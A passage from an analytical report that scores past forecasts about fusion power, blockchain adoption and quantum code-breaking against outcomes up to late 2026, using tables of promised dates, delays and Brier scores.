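In October 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it was developing a fusion reactor small enough to fit on a truck. It expected a test within a year, a prototype in five years and a reactor ready for use in ten. Lockheed published few results and later stopped the work without building the prototype.

Helion Energy, a company near Seattle, plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma with magnetic coils instead of using heat to make steam. SNS's *HELION* (2025) reprints a Reddit user's list of Helion's early promises, taken partly from the technology blog Next Big Future, so some of the wording is second-hand. In 2014 Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told the Wall Street Journal, "If our physics holds, we hope to reach that goal" (a net energy gain) within three years. Nuclear Engineering International's *Helion advances fusion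 energy program* omits the condition and gives the forecast as a reactor up and running in three years. Helion did not achieve a net energy gain in that time.

General Fusion, a Canadian company, uses pistons to squeeze plasma inside liquid metal. TAE Technologies, in California, holds plasma in a straight machine with particle beams and magnets. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC. The table includes a few promises from just outside 2010–2018 where those have the clearest dates.

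| Who and when | Claim | Date promised | Outcome by late 2026 | Signed error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Fusion, 2009 | A prototype power plant | 2019 | Not built | At least +7 |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | A prototype | 2019 | Not built, project ended | At least +7 |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | A reactor ready for use | 2024 | None | At least +2 |
| Helion, 2014 | Net energy gain, if the physics holds | 2017 | Not shown | At least +9 |
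| Helion, 2015 | A 50-megawatt pilot plant | 2019 | First plant under construction | At least +7 |
| MIT and CFS, March 2018 | A large magnet of a new, stronger type | 2021 | Tested in September 2021 | About 0 |
| MIT and CFS, March 2018 | A pilot power plant | 2033 | Planned for the early 2030s | Not yet due |
| TAE, January 2019 | Commercial fusion | 2024 | None | At least +2 |
| General Fusion, 2021 | A demonstration plant in England | 2025 | Dropped for a smaller machine in Canada | At least +1 |
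| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity from its Polaris prototype | 2024 | Not shown | At least +2 |
| CFS, 2021 | Net fusion energy from SPARC | 2025 | SPARC not yet finished | At least +1 |

The only success is the magnet. It was a component, not a whole machine, and the team could test it without making any plasma.

### Helion's delay in 2026

In 2023 Helion signed a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first power plant, Orion, by 2028. In February 2026 Kirtley still described the company as on schedule, according to *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026). *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that by September Helion had removed the prediction of electricity by 2028 from its website. Helion now promises "initial operations in 2028" on the site without defining the term. Jackie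 Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in Boston that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. The company now aims for full power by the end of 2030, according to *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (Heatmap News, 2026).

Commercial Fusion's *Takeaways from a webinar with Helion's Andrew Proffitt* reports that Proffitt was already giving 2029 as the date for the full 50 megawatts about a year after the Microsoft deal. That date has since slipped by only about a year. The bigger change is that Helion no longer clearly promises any electricity in 2028. According to Siebens, the Microsoft contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by the end of that year, which may not mean supplying power.

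Helion also changed its goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy turns into electricity, however much the machine consumes. The company said the industry had not defined net electricity well, but Neuhauser points out that it is a common term for generating more electricity than a reactor uses. The forecast should be judged by its 2021 wording and counted as a miss.

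Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees Celsius and produced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, both firsts for a private company. Two plasma physicists still doubt the approach. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed wrong by orders of magnitude. Helion's design needs the fuel ions to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably won't. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that it finishes each pulse before the ions cool. If Nicolas is right, the design would not work in 2030 or later.

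### The European roadmap

The official European plan is to learn from ITER, then build a demonstration power plant called DEMO. EFDA, which then coordinated European fusion research, wrote in *Fusion Electricity* (2012) that the European Commission had asked it for a technical roadmap to fusion electricity by 2050. The date came from that request, not from an estimate of how long the work would take, so it is better read as a goal than as a forecast.

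DEMO was to start operating in the early 2040s and supply a few hundred megawatts to the grid, according to Fusion Power Associates' *Europe Looks Toward Fusion Electricity in the 2040s* (2013). Construction would have to start in about 2030, Romanelli told a conference in *A Roadmap to the realization of fusion energy* (2013). Neither date has passed, but construction around 2030 now looks very unlikely, because EUROfusion's *The Road to Fusion Energy* lists the end of DEMO's pre-conceptual design phase among its recent achievements.

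Later documents kept the target date for fusion electricity even as ITER slipped. A slide by Figueiredo (2017) puts ITER at about 2025 and fusion electricity at about 2050. A EUROfusion version of the slide moves ITER to about 2030 but keeps electricity at 2050. The official update by EUROfusion (2018) gave a slightly less specific target, "the middle of the 21st century". The 2013 plan allowed 30 years between ITER's start and fusion electricity. With ITER starting in 2034, a 2050 target leaves 16 years for the same work.

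The Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an environmental group, recommended dropping this sequence and instead developing the technologies that both start-ups and a public plant would need. The European Commission has now moved some way in that direction. Its first fusion strategy was due in December 2025, according to the energy publisher Enlit, but came out a year later. It sets out a path to commercialisation by 2034, with two pilot facilities, one magnetic and one laser-based, running in the early 2030s, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026). The Commission hasn't chosen the sites. CFS began building SPARC in 2021 and hadn't finished five years later, so European facilities on a similar schedule would open in about 2033 at the earliest.

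### Why the schedules slip

Large engineering projects tend to run late, and fusion projects have extra reasons to, including that many of their parts are the first of their kind. One of ITER's modules stands about five storeys high and weighs some 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear. In 2022 ITER reported that the edges of some chamber sections did not match closely enough for welding and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. Workers had to lift out a module they had already lowered into the pit. A schedule drawn up in 2016 could not have included those repairs, and it had little slack to absorb them.

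Having many funders also slows the work. ITER's partners contribute mostly finished parts instead of cash, partly so that each country's industry learns to make them. Europe made five of the nine chamber sections and South Korea made four. If one partner delivers late, the others wait, and the managers in France can't simply switch suppliers. But the arrangement makes the project hard to cancel. ITER continued after the United States left in 1999, and the country rejoined in 2003, whereas Lockheed's reactor project ended when one company stopped paying for it.

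Redesign also adds years to fusion projects. ITER's partners ordered many parts before the designs were mature, and tighter safety rules after the 2011 Fukushima accident then forced changes to some parts that required changes to others. Other projects redesign between machines. Helion has built seven prototypes, each more powerful than the last, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*. Building quickly and learning from each machine is sensible, but a launch date that assumes the next prototype will behave as calculated is close to a best case. NIF's first three years of experiments, for example, did not go as predicted.

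### Stronger magnets and private money

Fusion's prospects have improved since the early 2010s partly because of a superconducting tape that carries large currents in much stronger magnetic fields than ITER's magnets can reach. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the field. The field at the centre of the plasma is 5.3 tesla in ITER and 12.2 in SPARC. That is 2.3 times as strong, which would multiply the power per cubic metre by about 28. SPARC's designers don't get all of that gain, but they expect a similar ratio of fusion power to heating power from a plasma with roughly a fortieth of ITER's volume. A smaller machine needs less of almost everything and takes less time to assemble.

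According to CFS's own account (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*), outside physicists who reviewed SPARC's early design worried mainly about whether anyone could build the magnets. The 2021 test mostly resolved this concern, and by August 2026 the company had tested 13 of the main production magnets. SPARC's design targets a Q above 10, so the plasma could perform much worse than planned and still exceed a Q of 1.

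The other change is private money. CFS has raised $4 billion, about 30% of the fusion industry's total, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), which implies a total of around $13 billion. A single company can order its own parts and change a design without needing seven governments to agree. But promising early dates also helps companies raise money. Neuhauser notes that bold claims helped Helion raise $1.5 billion, while almost every other developer was aiming for the 2030s at the earliest.

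*Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, as saying that SPARC was "about 80% complete" in August 2026. The company then expected to start operating it "in coming months". SPARC will begin with low-power plasmas and work up to net fusion energy, which CFS in 2025 was targeting for 2027. ITER was also about three-quarters of the way to first plasma in 2021, so a percentage like Mumgaard's is weak evidence about SPARC's schedule. Still, SPARC is much smaller and has one owner, so a delay of two or three years against its 2025 date looks far more likely than a delay like ITER's. CFS plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, in the early 2030s.

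### Is fusion always 30 years away?

According to an old joke, fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. Versions with 20 and 50 years are also common. Taken literally, the joke means that the expected date gets one year later every year. Five of the forecasts above have an early and a late version, which can be compared to test this.

| Forecast | Early version | Late version | Delay per calendar year |
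|---|---|---|---|
| ITER's first plasma | In 2006, for 2016 | In 2024, for 2034 | 1.0 |
| Helion's 50-megawatt plant | In 2015, for 2019 | In 2026, for 2030 | 1.0 |
| TAE's first commercial power | In 2019, for 2024 | In December 2025, for 2031 | 1.0 |
| A power plant from MIT and CFS | In 2018, for 2033 | In 2026, for the early 2030s | 0 |
| European fusion electricity | In 2012, for 2050 | In 2018, for mid-century | 0 |

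As in the joke that fusion is always decades away, the target dates for ITER, Helion and TAE receded as fast as time passed. But those dates were only ten years away for ITER and four to six for the two companies. TAE's chief executive, Michl Binderbauer, rejected the joke when he made his five-year promise.

The European and CFS dates haven't moved, but that is less impressive than it looks because they are long-range dates with a lot of slack, and an earlier step in each plan has already slipped. CFS has lost at least a year on SPARC out of the 15 it allowed itself, a much smaller share than the European planners, who have lost 14 of the 30 years between ITER's start and fusion electricity. Both dates could hold until the slack runs out and then start to slip like the others.

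Older forecasts fit the joke better. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. JET, a European tokamak, released a substantial amount from deuterium and tritium in 1991, about 16 years late. If Bhabha meant a usable power source, his forecast is at least 51 years late. A 1980 US law set the goal of a demonstration plant by 2000, and that plant is at least 26 years late.

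Fusion researchers often argue that these dates depended on money that never came, which is true of some of them. In 1976 US government planners drew up five budgets. The largest would have led to a demonstration reactor in about 1990, the second smallest in about 2005, and the smallest never. Actual spending soon fell below even the smallest. The argument is fair to the planners, who had said in advance that the dates depended on funding and that too little would mean no reactor. Lack of money also helps explain some of Helion's early misses, since the company raised most of its money from 2021 onwards. It does not explain why Helion missed its 2024 date for Polaris, which it announced along with a $500 million funding round, or why NIF, which had its laser and its budget, took ten years longer than planned.

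Experts still disagree about when commercial fusion reactors will arrive. McKenzie (2024), in *After Latest ITER Delay, Senators Quiz Fusion Experts over Commercial Reactor Timelines*, reported that they gave US senators differing estimates after ITER's 2024 delay. The joke is also a poor reason to expect no progress, since NIF passed the milestone its planners had promised and CFS delivered its magnet on schedule. A forecaster who added a decade to every fusion date would have been right about NIF but much too pessimistic about the magnet.

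## Executive surveys and market forecasts for blockchain

The best-known blockchain forecasts came from surveys of executives and from analysts' estimates of market size. Few of these executives and analysts were responsible for building the technology, whereas the dates for self-driving cars and fusion came mostly from people who were building the machines.

### Records without a record-keeper

Organisations that everyone trusts, such as banks and land registries, keep most records of ownership. On a blockchain the participants keep the record themselves, and their software rejects any entry that spends the same coin twice. In Bitcoin, which lets strangers pay each other without a bank, computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, and the winner adds the next block of entries. To change an old entry, a cheat would have to redo every puzzle since then and overtake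 all the honest participants.

Enthusiasts expected the same method to work for much more than money. But a blockchain protects an entry only after someone has made it. Bitcoins exist only in the record, so nothing outside it can contradict it. When an entry says that a shipping container is full, though, people still have to trust whoever typed it in.

### The World Economic Forum's survey

The clearest forecasts by executives are in the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015). The Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveyed executives and experts from the information and communications technology sector in March 2015 and received 816 responses. It asked when each of 21 "tipping points" would happen, and respondents could choose answers from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never".

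Two of the 21 were about blockchain. One was "10% of global gross domestic product stored on blockchain technology", which 57.9% of respondents expected by 2025. The other was "Tax collected for the first time by a government via a blockchain", which 73.1% expected by 2025.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Respondents who were nearly sure an event would happen by 2025 gave the same answer as those who thought it slightly more likely than not, so the survey can't be given a Brier score. The Forum also published an average year for each event, 2027 for the GDP item and 2023 for the tax item. These averages exclude everyone who answered "never", so they are too early to summarize what the whole group believed. The GDP average is later than 2025, even though most respondents chose 2025 or earlier, because a minority gave much later dates.

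The respondents were relatively cautious about the GDP item, and only one of the 21 events was expected by fewer of them. For 2025, 91% expected a tenth of people to be wearing clothes connected to the internet, 82% expected an implantable mobile phone to be on sale, 78% expected a tenth of cars in the United States to be driverless and 76% expected a surgeon to have transplanted a 3D-printed liver. None of these things happened. The respondents were optimistic about many technologies, so their optimism can't all have come from excitement about Bitcoin.

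One government was enough to fulfil the tax item. In November 2018 Ohio began letting businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin, and it stopped less than a year later after very few had done so. A payment company converted the bitcoin to dollars before the state received it. If Ohio's scheme counts, the event came four or five years before the average date in the survey. But the Forum's explanation of the item also described taxes built into the blockchain, such as a small charge on each transaction, which Ohio's scheme did not have.

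### How much of world GDP is on a blockchain?

The GDP item needs some interpretation, because GDP is the value of what the world produces in a year and can't be stored. The Forum's own starting point was the value of all bitcoin as a share of world GDP, so the natural way to score the forecast is to divide the market value of assets on blockchains by annual world GDP. The Forum put the value of all bitcoin at around $20 billion, or 0.025% of world GDP, which was too high. At September 2015 prices, it was about $3.4 billion.

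World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, so the 10% target for that year was $11.8 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projected output of $126.3 trillion for 2026. Stocktwits' *Are Stablecoins Keeping Liquidity Alive In The Crypto Market?* reports year-end figures from the data company CoinGecko. The table also includes stablecoins and tokenised assets, which hardly existed in 2015. Stablecoins are tokens that issuers keep at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Tokenised assets are tokens that give their holder a claim on a conventional asset, such as a bond, a fund or gold.

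| What is counted | End of 2025 | Share of 2025 GDP | Late 2026 | Share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cryptocurrencies, including stablecoins | $3.0 trillion | 2.5% | $1.72 trillion | 1.4% |
| Stablecoins only | $311 billion | 0.26% | $284 billion | 0.22% |
| Tokenised conventional assets | – | – | $46 billion | 0.04% |
| Stablecoin transactions over the whole year | $33 trillion | 28% | – | – |

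By the Forum's own method, the share was about 2.5% at the end of 2025, a quarter of the target. It was 3.7% at the market's peak a few months earlier, when cryptocurrencies were worth about $4.4 trillion. The forecast was wrong, although the share had grown to a hundred times the Forum's starting figure.

Most of that growth came from rising prices, which can fall without anyone moving records off a blockchain. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* that the market lost more than $420 billion in the week to December 5, 2026. That loss cut the share from about 1.7% of GDP to 1.4%.

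The figure is far lower if the forecast meant that ordinary assets would move onto blockchains. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Leads the $46.3 Billion Tokenized Real-World Asset Market* (2026) puts tokenised assets at $46.3 billion on October 25. CoinLab's *Real world assets tokenization* (2026) gives $39.5 billion three weeks later, so the total probably varies by source. Even the higher total would have to grow more than 270-fold to reach 10% of GDP.

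Counting transactions is the only way to score the forecast as correct. Users moved $33 trillion of stablecoins in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Transactions Rose to Record $33 Trillion in 2025* (2026). But the Forum's wording was "stored", and transfers count the same dollar each time it moves. The stock of stablecoins averaged about $260 billion during the year, so each one changed hands about 127 times on average, or about once every three days. Dividing the transfers by GDP also doesn't give a share of GDP, because GDP counts only final goods and services.

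### Forecasts of business value

Market researchers gave much larger and vaguer numbers. By October 2017, Gartner was forecasting that the "business value" of blockchain would reach $176 billion by 2025 and exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030, according to Unlock Blockchain (2017). That implies growth of about 78% a year from 2025 to 2030. Gartner (2019) repeated both numbers in July 2019. Three months later, Gartner (2019) still expected $3.1 trillion by 2030 but expected half of it by 2025, about $1.55 trillion and nearly nine times the July figure. One of the 2025 figures might be annual and the other cumulative, but a reader couldn't tell from the headline numbers.

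Gartner's forecast for 2025 can be called a great success or a bad miss depending on what "business value" includes. If it includes the gains of people who held cryptocurrencies, the market passed $176 billion in 2017, eight years early. If it means income from selling a blockchain product, even stablecoins, the most successful one, earned far less. Stablecoin issuers invest the dollars they take in and keep the interest, which at about 4% on $260 billion would have been roughly $10 billion in 2025. If it means money that companies saved by sharing records, the figures would have to be collected from the companies, because national accounts don't show the value that a type of database adds. The forecast therefore gives very little information about Gartner's judgement.

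The consultancy PwC estimated that blockchain could add $1.76 trillion to world GDP over a decade. This estimate can't be checked directly against GDP figures, because statisticians can't observe what GDP would have been without blockchain.

Gartner's more modest forecasts were more useful than its trillion-dollar ones to companies deciding whether to buy a blockchain platform. In the July 2019 release, it predicted that 90% of companies' existing blockchain platforms would need replacing by 2021 and that no single platform would dominate within five years.

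### Two flagship projects

In January 2018 IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced a platform, later named TradeLens, to replace the paper documents that accompany containers. It was meant to cut shipping costs and make cargo easier to track (Scott, *TradeLens*, 2018). The project attracted the users it seemed to need, and by mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers were using it, according to ABI Research. In October 2020 two of Maersk's biggest rivals, CMA CGM and MSC, finished connecting their systems and agreed to help validate entries (IBM, *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers*, 2020).

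Maersk and IBM gave up on TradeLens two years later. *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022) reported that the platform would close by the end of March 2023. Rotem Hershko of Maersk blamed the industry rather than the software, saying that "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved" (*Maersk and IBM to discontinue TradeLens, a blockchain-enabled global trade platform*).

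Hershko's explanation is plausible, since a shipping document is useful only if the ports, customs offices, banks and freight forwarders along the route all accept it. But a blockchain was supposed to make cooperation easier by removing the need for a trusted operator, and TradeLens had two operators. It ran on IBM's cloud, and Maersk had helped to build it. The blockchain therefore gave rival carriers little reason to feel less uneasy about sharing data through Maersk.

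The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) spent more on a blockchain system that it never launched. The system was meant to replace CHESS, which records who owns Australian shares and settles trades in them. According to Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project*, ASX had been working on it with the company Digital Asset since 2017 and first planned to launch it in April 2021. After several delays, ASX asked the consultancy Accenture to examine the project in August 2022. ASX had indicated that the system was nearly ready, but Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022), published that November, found that it was no more than 63% complete, according to Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?*.

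ASX stopped its blockchain project on November 17, 2022, and wrote off A$245–255 million (ASX, 2022). A year later it chose conventional software. The forecast launch date of April 2021 was at least five years too early, and the blockchain version will presumably never arrive.

ASX's plan never removed a trusted party either, since ASX would still have run the system. Critics had made this kind of objection early. Clarke (2022), in *ASX axes blockchain-based core replacement*, points to warnings that he and Steven Wilson published in 2016, including Wilson's article "Blockchain really only does one thing well". That one thing is letting strangers keep a shared record without a trusted party, and a stock exchange already has one. Even so, Euromoney notes that exchanges in Germany and Switzerland now use blockchain in less complex systems.

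### Forecasts of cryptocurrency prices

Sceptics who were right about company blockchain projects were not necessarily right about cryptocurrencies. Some well-known forecasters predicted bitcoin would become nearly worthless, while others predicted enormous gains. The table lists a few from each group who gave a price and a date.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast for the price of one bitcoin | Outcome |
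|---|---|---|
| Mark Williams, finance professor, December 2013 | Below $10 by mid-2014 | About $600 |
| Tim Draper, investor, September 2014 | $10,000 in three years | Reached in November 2017, about two months late |
| John McAfee, software entrepreneur, November 2017 | $1 million by the end of 2020 | About $29,000 |
| Kenneth Rogoff, economist, March 2018 | In ten years, $100 much likelier than $100,000 | Passed $100,000 in December 2024, then fell back |
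| Tim Draper, April 2018 | $250,000 by 2022 | Never above about $69,000 by then |

Williams's forecast was too low by a factor of at least 60, and McAfee's was too high by a factor of about 34. Draper got one forecast almost exactly right, then made a much worse one with the same confidence, so one accurate forecast of such a volatile price is weak evidence of skill. Rogoff's forecast isn't due until 2028. It already looks bad because the price has been above $100,000, but it could still come true in a sense if the price is below $100 on the day. These are a few memorable forecasts, so they don't show what sceptics or enthusiasts typically believed.

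Other sceptics made forecasts without dates. The investor Warren Buffett said in January 2018 that cryptocurrencies would come to a bad end, a prediction that the price on any one day cannot disprove.

Bitcoin fell to $43,303 on December 5, 2026, according to Berkowitz, from roughly $97,000 early in the year. That was still about ten times its price in September 2017, when Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, called it a fraud, so the crash has not vindicated the sceptics so far. The fall followed a US government warning that new methods found by AI companies, combined with advances in quantum computing, could threaten some encryption. ABC News' *Cryptocurrencies tumble as Bitcoin falls below $52,000* (2026) quotes James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares as saying there had been "no demonstrated attack that compromises Bitcoin". If broken encryption did one day make bitcoin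 worthless, economists who predicted a price of zero because bitcoin pays no income would have predicted the price correctly, but not the cause.

### Stablecoins

The most used blockchain product is a digital version of the dollar. An issuer takes a customer's dollar, puts it in a bank account or a short-term government bond, and creates a token that the customer can send to anyone at any hour and that the issuer promises to buy back for a dollar. The total value of these tokens rose 48.9% in 2025, according to Stocktwits, while the whole cryptocurrency market shrank by 10.4%. Transactions rose 72%, according to Bloomberg, and two tokens, USDC and Tether's USDT, accounted for 96% of them.

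IT-Online compares the $33 trillion of stablecoin transactions with about $16 trillion at the card network Visa. The comparison overstates the use of stablecoins for payments, because Visa's total is mostly purchases, while much of the stablecoin total comes from traders moving money between cryptocurrencies. IT-Online describes stablecoins as a default medium of exchange inside crypto markets but only "increasingly practical" for uses outside them.

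By late November 2026, the supply of stablecoins was $20.8 billion lower than at the start of the year, the first annual fall since 2023, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026). The total on November 27 was $283.62 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). The supply fell by less than 10%, while the cryptocurrency market as a whole lost more than 40% of its value between the end of 2025 and December 5.

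Governments have written laws for stablecoins. The European Union's rules took effect in June 2024. In July 2025, the US Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. The European rules haven't led to wide use of euro stablecoins. USDC, a dollar stablecoin, makes up more than 95% of the observable value of tokens that the EU regulates as electronic money, and euro tokens make up about 1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stablecoins Exceed $305 Billion* (2026).

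These laws also show how far the outcome is from the Forum's 2015 claim that blockchain "replaces the need for third-party institutions to provide trust". A stablecoin is worth a dollar only if the issuer has the dollar, so its holders depend on the issuer, the issuer's bank and the regulators who check the reserves. The blockchain does replace the bank's payment system, a smaller change but evidently one that people wanted.

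Hardly anyone seems to have forecast this clearly. None of the Forum's 21 tipping points mentions stablecoins, although Tether had issued its first tokens in 2014. Gartner came closest. It expected digital cash issued by companies to be the most valuable use of blockchain in the short term, accounting for nearly a quarter of the total value, according to Invest in Blockchain. Gartner was right about the kind of product, but the examples Invest in Blockchain gave were JPMorgan's JPM Coin, which the bank designed for its own clients, and a currency planned by Facebook. Facebook announced that currency as Libra in June 2019 and aimed to launch it in 2020, but met fierce opposition from regulators and gave up in early 2022 without launching it.

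### What executives can know

The Forum's respondents had little reason to be careful. They answered as part of a group, their industry would profit if the forecasts came true, and nobody was going to check their answers in 2025. Someone who had spent the year reading that blockchain would change everything could repeat it without consequence. The percentages are good evidence of what technology executives thought in 2015, and perhaps of what was fashionable to think, but weak evidence of what would happen by 2025.

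Analysts also had an incentive to forecast large markets. Gartner's October 2019 release promoted a book by its analysts on blockchain strategy and warned companies that the wrong approach would leave them exposed to competitors, a warning that would have been less urgent with a small forecast.

However, a penalty for error doesn't guarantee accuracy. ASX had a quarter of a billion Australian dollars at stake and access to every detail of the project, but it still thought the system was nearly ready when more than a third of the work remained. Executives' errors about their own projects are at least discovered eventually.

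Surveys probably give better information when they ask executives what their own organisation intends to do than when they ask about the world. Gartner (2022) reported that between 2016 and 2021 an average of 45% of chief information officers said their organisation had no interest in blockchain. Many interested organisations would not have had a working system, so the share using blockchain must have been much lower than 55%. A forecaster who looked only at those answers would have doubted that a tenth of the world economy was about to move onto blockchains. Gartner instead presented the figure as a sign that the officers were not yet "totally onboard".

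## Expert estimates and trend lines for quantum computing

Most forecasts about self-driving cars, fusion and blockchain gave a date but no probability. Some forecasts about quantum computing gave both, because banks and governments wanted to know how likely a quantum computer was to break their encryption by a given year.

### Physical and logical qubits

A qubit can hold a 0, a 1 or a combination of the two. Engineers make physical qubits from superconducting circuits, single atoms or ions (electrically charged atoms), among other things, and all of these qubits are fragile. According to Jaques's *Landscape of Quantum Computing*, which he updates as the field changes, a gate (one operation on the qubits) goes wrong about once in 1,000 tries on good machines and sometimes only once in 10,000. Breaking RSA-2048 encryption takes more than a billion gates in a row, so without error correction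 the output would be noise long before the machine finished.

A quantum code protects one logical qubit by spreading it over many physical ones. It can't store three copies and take a majority vote, as an ordinary computer can with a bit, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and reading a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. Extra qubits repeatedly check whether groups of neighbours still agree, and the pattern of disagreements shows where an error probably happened without revealing the data. The code has to catch both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the relation between the 0 and 1 parts of a combination.

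Error correction helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, which is about 1% for the surface code, the most studied error-correcting code. Above the threshold, extra qubits add errors faster than the code can fix them. Below it, the logical error rate falls exponentially as the code grows, but a larger code needs more physical qubits. Jaques estimates that a computation as long as the one that breaks RSA needs roughly 1,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit.

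### Why RSA-2048 became the test

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. In RSA-2048 the product is 2,048 binary digits long, far too long for any known method to factor on ordinary computers. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could find the primes quickly.

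Factoring is a good forecasting target because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the primes together. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) explain that they avoided asking when "useful" quantum computers would arrive because experts might take the word to mean anything from a few dozen noisy qubits to thousands of logical ones.

Factoring smaller numbers is a poor way to track progress because experimenters can pick numbers that happen to be easy. Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, pointed out that one quantum computation that factored 143 had also "factored" 56,153 without the experimenters noticing. Jaques argues that quantum computers won't properly factor even 35 until they run error-corrected computations, and that engineers will have solved most of the hard problems by then.

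The test also matters in practice, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a code-breaking machine is ten years away, an organisation needs five years to change its encryption, and its secrets must stay safe for eight years after that. The organisation should have started three years ago. This reasoning, which the mathematician Michele Mosca expressed as an inequality, is why even a modest probability of such a machine gets attention.

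### Forecasts made in the 2010s

Mosca argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) that organisations should change their encryption before large quantum computers exist. That year he estimated a one-in-seven chance that some fundamental public-key encryption tools would be broken by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2031. He repeated the estimate in *Quantum Computing*, an article for Canada's Global Risk Institute.

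| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosca, 2015 | One-in-seven chance of broken public-key encryption | 2026 | No quantum computer has broken it | Brier score 0.02 |
| Mosca, 2015 | 50% chance of the same | 2031 | Pending | – |
| Google, 2016–17 | Beat ordinary computers at some task | End of 2017 | Announced in October 2019 | +2 years |
| Google researchers, 2017 | Commercial uses for small quantum machines | 2022 | Experts still treated this as a future event in 2024 | At least +2 years |
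| IBM, 2018 | Quantum computing "mainstream" | 2023 | Depends on the meaning of "mainstream" | Not scorable |
| US National Academies, 2018 | A machine that breaks RSA-2048 is very unlikely within a decade | 2028 | None exists | Right so far |
| Mikhail Dyakonov, 2018 | No useful machine in the foreseeable future | No date | – | Not scorable |
| Gil Kalai, 2016 | Noise will prevent good quantum error correction | No date | Error correction has worked on several machines | Looks wrong |

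Mosca's score of 0.02, which is (1/7)², is good, but someone who thought the event impossible would have scored 0. The 2031 forecast will be a harder test.

In 2016 and 2017, Google's team aimed to have a quantum computer beat ordinary computers by the end of 2017, on a task chosen to be as hard as possible for them. In 2019 Google announced that a 53-qubit chip had finished such a task in 200 seconds and that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years. IBM replied that 2.5 days would be enough. Researchers later found much faster methods for ordinary computers, so Google had overestimated its lead, but it had reached its milestone about two years late.

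The task had no practical use, and the forecast of useful machines was much less accurate. In March 2017 Google researchers argued in the journal *Nature* that small quantum devices could have commercial uses within five years. Seven years later, more than half of the panelists who answered Mosca and Piani's question about commercial uses put the chance at about 50% or better within the next five years. Jaques thinks there may be a "dead zone", in which machines are past the demonstration stage but still too small to be useful, followed by a sudden jump to breaking encryption.

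The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made the most careful forecast. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) quotes them as saying it was "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine able to break RSA-2048 within the next decade. They gave no probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score for the forecast, even if it holds until the end of 2028.

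Dyakonov, a physicist, objected that a useful machine would need at least 1,000 qubits, whose state takes about 10³⁰⁰ continuously varying numbers to describe, and he thought nobody could ever control that many. The usual reply is that error-correcting codes don't have to control them all, because their checks have yes-or-no results, which turn small continuous errors into a limited set of flips that can be undone. Kalai, a mathematician, predicted that engineers would never get noise low enough for good error-correcting codes. In 2024 Google's Willow chip stored a logical qubit that lasted more than twice as long as the chip's best physical qubit, which is strong evidence against that prediction. Kalai and colleagues have questioned the data behind Google's 2019 result, but other teams using atoms and ions have also shown working error correction.

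The security expert Bruce Schneier had predicted that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away. He publicly withdrew the prediction in August 2015, after the US National Security Agency announced plans to move to new encryption. He said the agency was acting as if quantum computers would come much sooner, and that he deferred to its expertise. His original estimate of 2045 to 2055 may still turn out to be right.

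### The yearly expert survey

Since 2019 Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed quantum researchers for the Global Risk Institute. Their main question has always been how likely somebody is to build, within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Experts choose one of seven answers, from "extremely unlikely (<1% chance)" to "extremely likely (>99% chance)".

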